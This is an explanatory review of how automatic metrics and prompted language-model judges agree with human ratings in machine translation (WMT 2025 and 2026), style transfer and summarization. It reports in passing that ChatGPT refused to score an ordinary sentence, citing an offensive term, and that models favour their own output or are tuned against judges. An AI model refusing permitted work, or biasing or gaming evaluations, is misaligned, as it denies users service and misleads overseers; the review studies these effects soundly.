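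chrF's 17 percent for Serbian is odd. A translation in Latin letters should share almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference, so chrF ought to have caught it easily. Perhaps many of the Serbian translations that people scored below 10 had failed for reasons other than script.

The judges best at spotting catastrophic translations weren't always the best at ranking systems, although missing such failures could distort a ranking by placing a system that often uses the wrong script too high. CometKiwi was the fourth-best automatic judge at catching these failures, on average over six languages, but one of the worst at ranking systems. GEMBA V2 ranked systems well despite placing 30th out of 45 at catching them.

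### What stayed unexplained

None of these explanations accounts for how well chrF and YiSi-1 perform on individual segments. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs further analysis.

The way WMT chose texts for human rating may have contributed to this result. The organizers used chrF to select the half of the inputs with the most varied translations. This would leave out texts whose translations had similar wording but differed in one important detail, such as a wrong number, and overlap metrics are weak on those texts. The organizers haven't tested whether the selection favored overlap metrics, but rating a random sample of the omitted texts would show whether it did.

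Every kind of judge did poorly on languages with little training data. On a separate set of 11 African language pairs at WMT 2025, most correlations with human ratings were below 0.4.

### How large a difference has to be

Lavie and colleagues also used the 2025 data to estimate, for each judge, how far apart two systems' scores must be for there to be an 80 percent chance that human ratings show a statistically significant difference in the same direction. They estimated, too, the smaller gap at which the judge's own scores are likely to show a significant difference.

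| Judge | Gap that human ratings would probably confirm | Gap that is probably significant in the judge's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude 4 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| TASER-Ref | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| GEMBA V2 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |

If GPT-4.1 gives one system an average of 82 and another 80, the difference is probably significant by GPT-4.1's own scores, but it is too small to give much confidence that people would prefer the same system. The judges' scales differ, so a larger gap in the table doesn't mean a worse judge. The gaps are averages over many language pairs, and Lavie and colleagues warn against using them instead of a significance test or human evaluation.

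### The 2026 campaign

In 2026, the strongest prompted judges led at both the segment and system levels. Tencent's report *Hy-MT3* reproduces selected results from the WMT organizers' findings, which Alon Lavie and colleagues presented at the conference in Budapest in October. These results cover WMT's eight priority translation directions and use Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) for segments and soft pairwise accuracy for systems.

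| Judge | Type | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU, a version of BLEU | Overlap | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET, largest version | Trained | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly | Prompted, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | Word vectors, no ratings | 0.496 | 0.858 |
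| CometKiwi | Trained | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best prompted judges therefore didn't show the split between system-level and segment-level results seen in 2025. Their lead over COMET-22 was larger on segments than on systems, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. Trained metrics were again weak at ranking systems, with both COMET-22 and xCOMET behind chrF. Prompting alone still didn't guarantee good results, since gemba-poly, built on an older open model, lost to chrF at both levels.

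Tencent's selection leaves out most of the entries, including every version of MetricX, so it can't show how well the best trained metric of 2026 did. The organizers subtitled their findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference program. This is consistent with the results of Guttmann and colleagues, whose prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked systems better than trained metrics did. The failure of gemba-poly, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters, suggests that size matters less than the choice of model and prompt.

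The later campaign used newer judges and showed raters three translations side by side. The measure also changed from tie-calibrated accuracy to PDP, which doesn't count ties as wrong answers in the same way. If ties held back Claude 4 and similar models in 2025, the new measure alone would have improved their position.

The references had changed as well, probably to the disadvantage of chrF and COMET-22. For some languages, they were machine translations that trained metrics had helped to select. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the selected English–Chinese references received an average human score of 66.0 on 70 segments, 11.3 points below the average of six strong translation systems on the same segments. A metric that compares a good translation with a worse reference tends to penalize the translation for being different.

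In the same study, the metrics used for selection correlated weakly with the human scores on documents without images, audio or video, at 0.07 for MetricX and 0.19 for CometKiwi. This is partly expected, because the test included only translations that the metrics had already chosen, which left less variation to predict. The 11-point gap is stronger evidence that the selection went wrong.

Some entries competed with scores converted from lists of errors. According to WMT26 (2026), the organizers subtracted 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. "I don't speak Spanish!", with one major and two minor errors, would get 100 − 10 − 5 = 85 as a translation of "Non parliamo italiano". If the judge marked the whole sentence as one major error, the score would be 0. A low rank for a converted entry may therefore reflect the conversion as much as the judge.

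### Tencent's own judge

Tencent compared a judge called TransRubric with results that the organizers of the 2026 comparison had already published. TransRubric wasn't an official entry. It checks a translation against a list of criteria, marks the type and severity of each problem, and gives a score from 0 to 100. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the underlying model, it reached 0.744 for segments and 0.920 for systems. The organizers' plain prompt with the same model reached 0.736 and 0.924, so the more elaborate method made almost no difference.

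Tencent then compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators, using other models as judges. The test used 217 source texts in English or Chinese, each with three translations. English translation experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to produce the gold standard. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9 percent of the time, while the annotators averaged 54.7 percent and the best of them reached 61.3 percent. The annotators had an advantage because the gold standard came from their scores.

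The report also describes TransRubric as far more consistent than people. Its scores from ten runs on one translation had a typical spread of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the ten annotators. But this compares one judge with itself and ten people with one another. It would have been fairer to compare the ten annotators with ten different language models, or the ten runs with one person scoring the same translation ten times.

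### Cohere's comparison

Prompted judges also came out ahead on individual segments in a test by Cohere, which used the older type of measure. *North Small Translate*, from September 2026, compares judges with the company's own human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. The prompted judge was GPT-5.4. The figures are accuracy with ties, in percent.

| Judge | Segment-level accuracy |
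|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, separate scores for fluency and accuracy of meaning | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4, single score | 50.6 |
| xCOMET | 44.9 |
| spBLEU | 43.7 |

Cohere's results confirm only part of WMT's 2025 findings, though Cohere presents them as confirmation. In 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 on individual segments, behind spBLEU at 0.551 and COMET-22 at 0.539, while Cohere found the opposite order. Both found that a trained metric can do about as badly as counting words, and that strong general models can do better than both, though WMT found the latter only when ranking translation systems.

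The comparison helps explain why prompted judges moved ahead on segments between 2025 and 2026. If the only reason were that WMT replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with PDP, GPT-5.4 should have lost under the older measure, but it won by nearly six points. Better models are therefore probably part of the explanation, though differences in the data could also have produced the result. Cohere's languages, texts and raters differed from WMT's, and Cohere didn't report how often its raters tied, which strongly affects tie-calibrated accuracy.

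Cohere also has an interest in the result. It trains its translation model with prompted judges and uses one for its main evaluation, in which the model outperforms the competitors tested. Tom Kocmi, the report's lead author, is one of GEMBA's two creators and an organizer of WMT's translation task. The report discloses his WMT role. The ratings are internal, so nobody outside the company can check the figures. However, the 2026 WMT results support the same conclusion, using ratings that Cohere didn't control alone.

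Cohere suggests that xCOMET declined because, when translations contain few real errors, small differences in score mostly reflect the metric's bias toward certain wordings. In Cohere's own tests, human raters found at least one major error in 15.8 percent of the same system's translations of segments from WMT's 2024 texts and in 24.0 percent of those from 2026, though the raters and some details of the procedure differed between the two tests. But xCOMET finished in the top group on the easier 2024 texts and far down the list on the harder 2026 ones, the opposite of what we would expect if this explanation were right. The age of xCOMET's training data is more consistent with when the decline occurred.

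### Tuning to a prompted judge

Developers now tune translation systems to prompted judges too, which could make these judges less reliable, as it did COMET-22. Cohere kept machine translations as training data only if a prompted judge scored them above 70. In a later stage of training, it used a language model's judgments directly as the reward. That stage made translations more accurate in meaning but worsened translations into a few languages with little training data, which Cohere attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. The average score went from 80.1 to 80.0, and a further round of training reversed the losses.

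In 2025, removing tuned systems hardly changed the results for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, probably because few developers had yet optimized for prompted judges. That may no longer hold in campaigns where systems like Cohere's compete.

A model can also have an advantage when it helps to judge its own translations. Tencent's main evaluation averaged TransRubric scores from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen3.5 model. Among the translation systems that reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 94.1, two points ahead of the next. When Tencent scored the same translations using GEMBA with an OpenAI model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came fourth, 0.6 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't prove self-preference, because the top four GEMBA scores were close and the two evaluations used different prompts as well as different judges. Rescoring the translations with TransRubric and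 another developer's model would show how much of DeepSeek's lead remains.

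## Style transfer and summarization: prompted models against trained metrics

WMT collects new human ratings of translations every year, but there is no comparable source of ratings for summaries and rewritten sentences. Researchers who want a trained metric for these tasks often use BLEURT or COMET, which were trained on ratings of translations. A prompted judge needs no ratings, and one model can score meaning, style or fluency depending on the instructions.

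### Formal and informal sentences

In 2023, Lai and colleagues compared ChatGPT with BLEURT and COMET on style transfer. They used 80 English sentences, 40 to make more formal and 40 to make more informal. Each sentence had nine rewrites, eight from automatic systems and one from a person. Each rewrite had six human judgments. ChatGPT scored the rewrites from 0 to 100 for preserved meaning, style and fluency, with a separate request for each quality.

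The table shows the results for preserved meaning. The system column gives the percentage of system pairs in the right order, and the other two columns give Kendall's tau multiplied by 100.

| Judge | System level | Sample level | Dataset level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 94.4 | 65.5 | 52.9 |
| COMET-22 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| ChatGPT | 87.5 | 55.9 | 54.3 |
| BERTScore | 86.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| chrF | 77.8 | 39.5 | 34.6 |
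| BLEU | 58.3 | 31.8 | 24.8 |

The system-level differences are small. Of the 72 pairs of systems across both directions, BLEURT ordered 68 correctly, COMET-22 65 and ChatGPT 63. The sample-level gap is larger. Assuming no ties, BLEURT picked the better of two rewrites about 83 percent of the time and ChatGPT about 78 percent. At the dataset level, ChatGPT was slightly ahead. Leaving out the human-written rewrites changed the ranking only at the system level, where BERTScore moved ahead of COMET-22 and ChatGPT.

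Splitting the results by direction shows where ChatGPT fell behind. Each cell gives the system, sample and dataset levels in that order.

| Judge | Made more formal | Made more informal |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 94.4 / 68.7 / 48.0 | 94.4 / 62.3 / 57.5 |
| COMET-22 | 91.7 / 57.8 / 44.4 | 88.9 / 60.2 / 56.7 |
| ChatGPT | 80.6 / 46.8 / 48.3 | 94.4 / 64.9 / 60.6 |

When the task was to make sentences more informal, ChatGPT did at least as well as BLEURT at every level. It fell behind BLEURT only when the task was to make sentences more formal.

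### The untested explanation

Lai and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT fell behind BLEURT at the sample level because its scores were inconsistent. For example, it gave identical sentences scores of 90 and 100. They did not test this explanation. General inconsistency should have hurt ChatGPT both when sentences were made formal and when they were made informal, but it didn't. The explanation could still hold if the systems produced identical rewrites more often when making sentences formal. That is plausible, since some sentences only need their capitals and punctuation corrected to become formal, while there are many ways to make a sentence casual.

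Spearman's attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how much random error in ChatGPT's scores would explain the whole gap between its correlation of 46.8 and BLEURT's 68.7. The reliability of ChatGPT's scores would have to be (46.8/68.7)² = 0.46, which means that more than half of the variation in its scores for rewrites of the same sentence would be random.

Lai and colleagues published ChatGPT's scores, so a first test could give identical rewrites the same score and recalculate tau without querying the model again. A fuller test would have the same model score every set of rewrites ten times, in a different order each time, and average the results. If the sample-level correlation then came close to BLEURT's, inconsistency was the main cause of the gap. If it stayed near 47, ChatGPT must have disagreed with people systematically about which formal rewrites kept the meaning.

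### Comparing a rewrite with its source

Lai and colleagues used BLEURT and COMET to compare each rewrite with the original sentence, because a reference often isn't available. Neither metric was trained for this, since BLEURT normally takes a reference and COMET normally takes a source in another language.

BLEURT was designed to compare text with human-written references, but it agreed more closely with people when it compared rewrites with their source. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, reused existing human ratings and found that BLEURT's Pearson correlation with them was 0.80 using the source and 0.59 using references. A rewrite that keeps the meaning usually resembles its source but can differ a lot from any one reference.

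Relying on resemblance is also a weakness, because a similarity metric can't distinguish a change of style from a change of meaning. Pauli and colleagues built a test set of 500 rewrites to expose this. Each source sentence has one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that stays close to the original wording but contains an error. One task was to make "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" sound more positive. The first rewrite has the "Great Presidents" strengthening "important ties over lunch". The second wrongly has the Chinese president enjoying lunches with "the Brazilian first lady".

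The table compares three metrics with Llama 3 70B, an open model that Pauli and colleagues prompted to score content preservation on a five-point scale. The values are Pearson correlations with human ratings.

| Rewrites | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System outputs from Lai and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| System outputs, average of five datasets | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
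| Human-written, average of three datasets | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| New test set | −0.17 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

The new test set is deliberately hard for similarity metrics, since the rewrite with the error nearly always looks more like the source than the correct one does. Real systems' errors don't follow this pattern so consistently. Still, the results suggest that BLEURT agreed with people on older data partly because the good rewrites happened to stay close to the source. The test would be more realistic if it included output from systems that restyle a whole sentence but get one fact wrong.

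Pauli and colleagues didn't test COMET. They computed one correlation across all the outputs, so their results don't settle the sample-level question. ChatGPT was already ahead of BLEURT on that kind of correlation in 2023.

### Judging style and fluency

BLEURT and COMET don't measure style, so Lai and colleagues compared ChatGPT with three models trained on examples of formal and informal text. ChatGPT ranked systems by style most accurately, getting 76.4 percent of pairs right, against 72.2 percent for the best of the three. At the dataset level, the best trained model scored higher, with 40.3 against ChatGPT's 31.2.

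At the sample level, the reported averages are almost equal, at 41.9 for ChatGPT and 41.5 for the best trained model. However, ChatGPT's average doesn't match its reported scores of 63.1 for formal rewrites and 30.8 for informal ones, which would average 47.0. The informal score is also unreliable because it drops to 15.9 without the human-written versions. The raters hardly agreed with each other on informal rewrites, where their sample-level agreement was 15.4, compared with 58.5 for formal ones. This limits how well a judge can agree with them on informality.

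ChatGPT's clearest advantage was on fluency, where it was compared with GPT-2, an older language model. Lai and colleagues had trained GPT-2 further on text in the target style and used it to score each sentence by how predictable it was. The two models ranked systems about equally well, but ChatGPT led by 51.1 to 37.7 at the sample level and by 42.5 to 32.0 at the dataset level.

Asking ChatGPT to rate all three qualities in one prompt gave mixed results. Its sample-level correlation for meaning fell from 55.9 to 48.0, but its system-level accuracy for fluency rose from 83.3 to 91.7. The combined prompt was also more than three times as long, so the differences could be due to its length or to rating the qualities together. ChatGPT sometimes refused to give a score. For "Not all guys break up with their girl", the stated reason was that the sentence contained an offensive term.

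### Early studies of summaries and stories

In *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023), Wang, Liang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on five existing datasets of human ratings. They entered the prompts on the ChatGPT website in February and March 2023. The table gives average sample-level Spearman correlations for three of the datasets, with ChatGPT's best prompt for each.

| Dataset | ChatGPT | Best other metric | ROUGE-1 |
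|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.425 | 0.385 (BARTScore, trained on news summaries) | 0.192 |
| NewsRoom (news summaries) | 0.504 | 0.650 (BARTScore) | 0.119 |
| OpenMEVA (short stories) | 0.507 | 0.324 (predictability of the text) | 0.014 |

None of the metrics compared with ChatGPT was trained on human quality ratings. BARTScore, a forerunner of GPTScore, measures how likely the language model BART is to generate the summary given the article. MoverScore compares word vectors, as BERTScore does, and PRISM uses a paraphrasing model. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT could beat ROUGE by a wide margin, but not whether it could beat BLEURT or COMET.

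ChatGPT did best on stories, where a good continuation can look nothing like the reference. It was competitive on BAGEL, a set of short descriptions generated from structured data, but its best correlation for overall quality was 0.310, against 0.343 for a version of BARTScore.

On RealSumm, ChatGPT did much worse than ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with the reference. ChatGPT reached 0.195 when the prompt asked for a star rating and included the reference, while ROUGE-1 reached 0.498. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how RealSumm's creators collected the human ratings. Raters split the reference summary into separate facts, then counted how many of them appeared in each generated summary. This suits ROUGE because a summary that shares many words with the reference will usually share many of its facts too. A summary that chooses other important facts gets a low rating,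 even if a reader would like it.

ChatGPT didn't have much of an advantage over DAE, an older program for checking facts, when it was asked to follow the raters' method either. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) gave it the list of facts and asked which ones each summary contained. ChatGPT was right 64.4 percent of the time, and DAE 63.0 percent.

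### Good rankings of systems, weak scores for summaries

Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, which come from 16 systems summarizing 100 articles each. They asked for four ratings from 1 to 5 in a single request, at temperature 0. The table gives Spearman correlations with the average of three experts' ratings.

| Quality | System level | Sample level | Dataset level |
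|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 0.833 | 0.435 | 0.425 |
| Relevance | 0.901 | 0.433 | 0.445 |
| Fluency | 0.889 | 0.419 | 0.410 |
| Coherence | 0.832 | 0.561 | 0.557 |

ChatGPT beat every other metric on every quality in this table, but BLEURT and COMET were again left out. The comparison included ROUGE, BERTScore, MoverScore and several versions of BARTScore. The gap between 0.889 and 0.419 for fluency is the usual effect of averaging, here over 100 summaries per system.

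The system-level result for fluency was better than one expert's 0.843. Gao and colleagues compared each expert with an average that included the expert's own ratings, which gave the experts an advantage. On individual summaries, however, the experts did much better, with correlations of 0.613 to 0.847 for fluency.

Changing the prompt seemed to eliminate ChatGPT's ability to rank systems. When Gao and colleagues added definitions of the four qualities, the system-level correlation for fluency fell to 0.606, and when they also added the experts' step-by-step instructions, it fell to 0.016. They conclude that ChatGPT's performance depends heavily on the prompt.

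Missing scores may be a better explanation. The sample-level correlation for fluency was 0.347 with definitions alone and 0.349 with the instructions. A judge that ranks the systems on each article about equally well under both prompts should not fail to rank them on average under one. With the instructions, about 1 percent of the replies contained no valid rating, compared with none under the original prompt. The paper treats these ratings as missing and doesn't explain how it averaged a system's remaining scores. If one missing rating made a system's whole average unusable, the system ranking would fail while the sample-level results hardly changed.

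### A preference for predictable text

Prompted judges also make systematic errors on summaries. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on SummEval, collecting more than 560,000 replies in total. They measured how predictable each summary was by its perplexity under a GPT-3 model. A perplexity of 6 means that predicting the next token was, on average, as hard as choosing among six equally likely options.

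The table shows the average perplexity of summaries at each level of coherence, first as GPT-4 rated them and then as the experts did.

| Coherence rating | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

Some link between unpredictable text and low ratings is reasonable, because garbled text is both unpredictable and bad. The link is weak in the experts' ratings but much stronger in GPT-4's.

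GPT-4 also tended to rate summaries higher when the article being summarized was more predictable. Articles whose summaries it rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those rated 5. For the experts' ratings, the averages were almost the same, at 7.67 and 7.63. This is better evidence of a bias, since an unusual article doesn't make its summary incoherent. Stureborg and colleagues call it a preference for the familiar, though GPT-4 may also just be worse at judging summaries of unusual articles. They didn't test whether trained metrics have the same problem.

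### Scores that influence one another

When GPT-4 rated all four qualities in one reply, its first rating largely determined the next. Its scores for coherence and for consistency with the article had a correlation of 0.979, while the experts' had a correlation of 0.315. A summary can read smoothly and still get the facts wrong, but GPT-4 rarely rated a summary high on one quality and low on the other. GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts on coherence also fell from 0.400 when it rated coherence first to 0.368 when it rated coherence last.

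Gao and colleagues found the same problem with ChatGPT, whose ratings of fluency and coherence had a correlation of 0.960. Adding definitions lowered the correlation to 0.843. Asking the model to rate one quality per request, as G-Eval does, avoids the problem but costs more.

A judge's agreement with people may come partly from the summary alone. Stureborg and colleagues removed the article from the prompt and had GPT-3.5 rate how relevant the summary was to it. The correlation with expert ratings fell from 0.330 to 0.183, but it should have fallen close to zero because relevance can't be assessed without the article. GPT-3.5 was presumably relying on features that good summaries often share, such as polished wording.

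GPT-4's repeated scores agreed with one another less than the experts' scores did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.587 against 0.659). Averaging ten scores at temperature 1 gave a higher Kendall's tau than using one score at temperature 0 on a scale from 1 to 5 (0.397 against 0.339), but a lower one on a scale from 1 to 10 (0.389 against 0.428). The way Kendall's tau handles ties may be part of the reason, as in the G-Eval study.

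### Whether models prefer their own summaries

A judge that favors its own writing would distort any comparison that includes its own output. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) looked for this bias in 20 evaluators built on BART, T5, several GPT models, FLAN-T5 and a model from Cohere. The models summarized 500 articles from each of two news datasets, and each evaluator scored every model's summaries.

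The evaluators tended to give the highest scores to summaries from the model they were built on. The effect was strongest when the evaluator saw no reference and matched the model that wrote the summary in size and training. Many evaluators also preferred long summaries, while those trained on one-sentence summaries preferred short ones.

These evaluators scored each summary by its likelihood, as GPTScore does, rather than by writing a rating. A model generates text to which it assigns a high likelihood, so this method almost inevitably gives a model's own output a high score. The result therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a prompted judge.

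In the study's small check against human ratings, experts gave SummEval summaries by BART and T5 nearly the same average, 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5. BART-based evaluators still scored BART's summaries higher, and some T5-based ones scored T5's higher. Liu and colleagues say they had too few rated summaries to tell which evaluator was best.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tested models prompted to choose between two news summaries. One experiment trained models to recognize their own summaries. After two training examples, one model scored 0.631 for recognizing its own summaries and 0.618 for preferring them. After 500 examples, it scored 0.896 and 0.898. The joint increase suggests that recognition and preference are connected, although the training might have raised both scores without one causing the other.

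Later work found that a model can be biased for or against its own summaries. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared the score each model gave its own summaries with the average score other evaluators gave them. This is a fairer test, because a model that writes better summaries should get high scores from the others too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own.

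ChatGPT was not clearly biased toward itself either. In *Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content*, Ji, Gong and colleagues (2023) had it rate five models' answers, including its own, to 3,000 Chinese prompts. People saw a large gap in quality between ChatGPT's answers and those of text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, but ChatGPT rated the two almost equally. The two models are closely related, so any bias ChatGPT had toward its own answers may have extended to those of text-davinci-003.

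Ji and colleagues compared ChatGPT only with people, not with any trained metric. ChatGPT's Spearman correlation with human rankings was 0.53 overall, 0.80 for open-ended writing, and only 0.30 for traditional language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The high correlation for open-ended writing is consistent with what Wang and colleagues found for stories.

### COMET outside translation

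Two newer studies included COMET, and both found that it worked well on summaries in several languages. In *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), Google's Gemini, prompted as a judge, correlated less well with human ratings of coherence and completeness than any of the other multilingual neural metrics. This held for languages with plenty of training data and for those with little. The paper attributes COMET's good results to its training on human ratings.

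*SteerEval* (2026) also found COMET a strong baseline, including in German, where prompted judges did consistently badly. The authors call this surprising because COMET is much smaller and was designed for translation, but they advise caution in comparing it with the prompted judges because the test set had been modified. Correlations were fairly low for every kind of judge. Even so, the two studies support the early finding that a metric trained on translations can compete with a general model on other tasks, at least in languages other than English.

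Results for removing toxic language depend on what the judge rates. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) covers nine languages and six prompted models, including DeepSeek-V3 and two small versions of GPT-4.1. For fluency, XCOMET-LITE, a metric from the COMET family, was significantly better than the prompted models only in Amharic and Chinese and did worse in most languages. For preserved content, a metric that compares the texts' vectors had the highest correlation in six languages. Both the prompted models' lead on fluency and the similarity metrics' strength on content match what Lai and colleagues found in 2023.

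Prompted judges can outperform conventional metrics on one task and do worse on another in the same field. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested judges on software tasks. For programs translated between programming languages, the best prompted method reached a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings, compared with at most 0.34 for conventional metrics. For written descriptions of what a program does, the prompted judges barely reached 0.30, while the conventional metrics did better but stayed below 0.50.

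### Current models and style

*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) is the most recent large test of style transfer, and it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The task was to rewrite one text in the style of another. The dataset has about 10,000 items in ten languages, each with two rewrites. Three people rated every rewrite for style match, factual accuracy, usability, and whether content from the style sample had leaked into it.

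The table gives the absolute values of Spearman correlations with the average human rating for the first three qualities. The LaBSE model compares the meaning of texts in different languages, and edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another.

| Judge | Style | Factual accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
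| GPT-5.5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| LaBSE | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Edit distance | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Style was still the hardest quality to judge, even for strong models. On pairs of rewrites where people clearly preferred one style, GPT-5.5 agreed with them no more often than chance, while Google's open Gemma model did much better. Disagreement between raters can't fully explain this, because their average alpha for style was 0.76.

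Jangra and de Wynter argue that such correlations underrate simple metrics. LaBSE's score rose with the human style rating in most languages but fell in Frisian and Japanese, so its average correlation was close to zero. They therefore trained a small model for each language and quality to predict the human rating from a judge's score, and measured how much this improved on always guessing the average rating:

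quality = (error of the constant guess − error with the judge) / (error of the constant guess − error of one human rater)

If the constant guess is off by 1.0 point on average, the prediction by 0.7 and a human rater by 0.4, the quality is (1.0 − 0.7)/(1.0 − 0.4) = 0.5. A quality of 1 means the prediction is as close to the other raters' consensus as one person's rating is.

By this measure, LaBSE and a simple count of copied text scored 0.43 for style, higher than any individual prompted judge. Combining all the metrics raised the score to 0.78. The simple metrics needed human ratings in each language to score this well, so they were in effect small trained metrics.

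The measure also depends on how much the human raters agree. Model judges tended to score higher on it in languages where people agreed less, because a single rater was then easier to match. For usability in Japanese, some judges scored above 1 because one of the three raters often disagreed with the other two.

Jangra and de Wynter tested 32 metrics but not BLEURT or COMET, so their study can't show whether a current model would beat BLEURT on the sentences that ChatGPT scored in 2023. The other studies from 2025 and 2026 described here don't show this either, and none of them compares prompted judges with BLEURT or COMET on dialogue.
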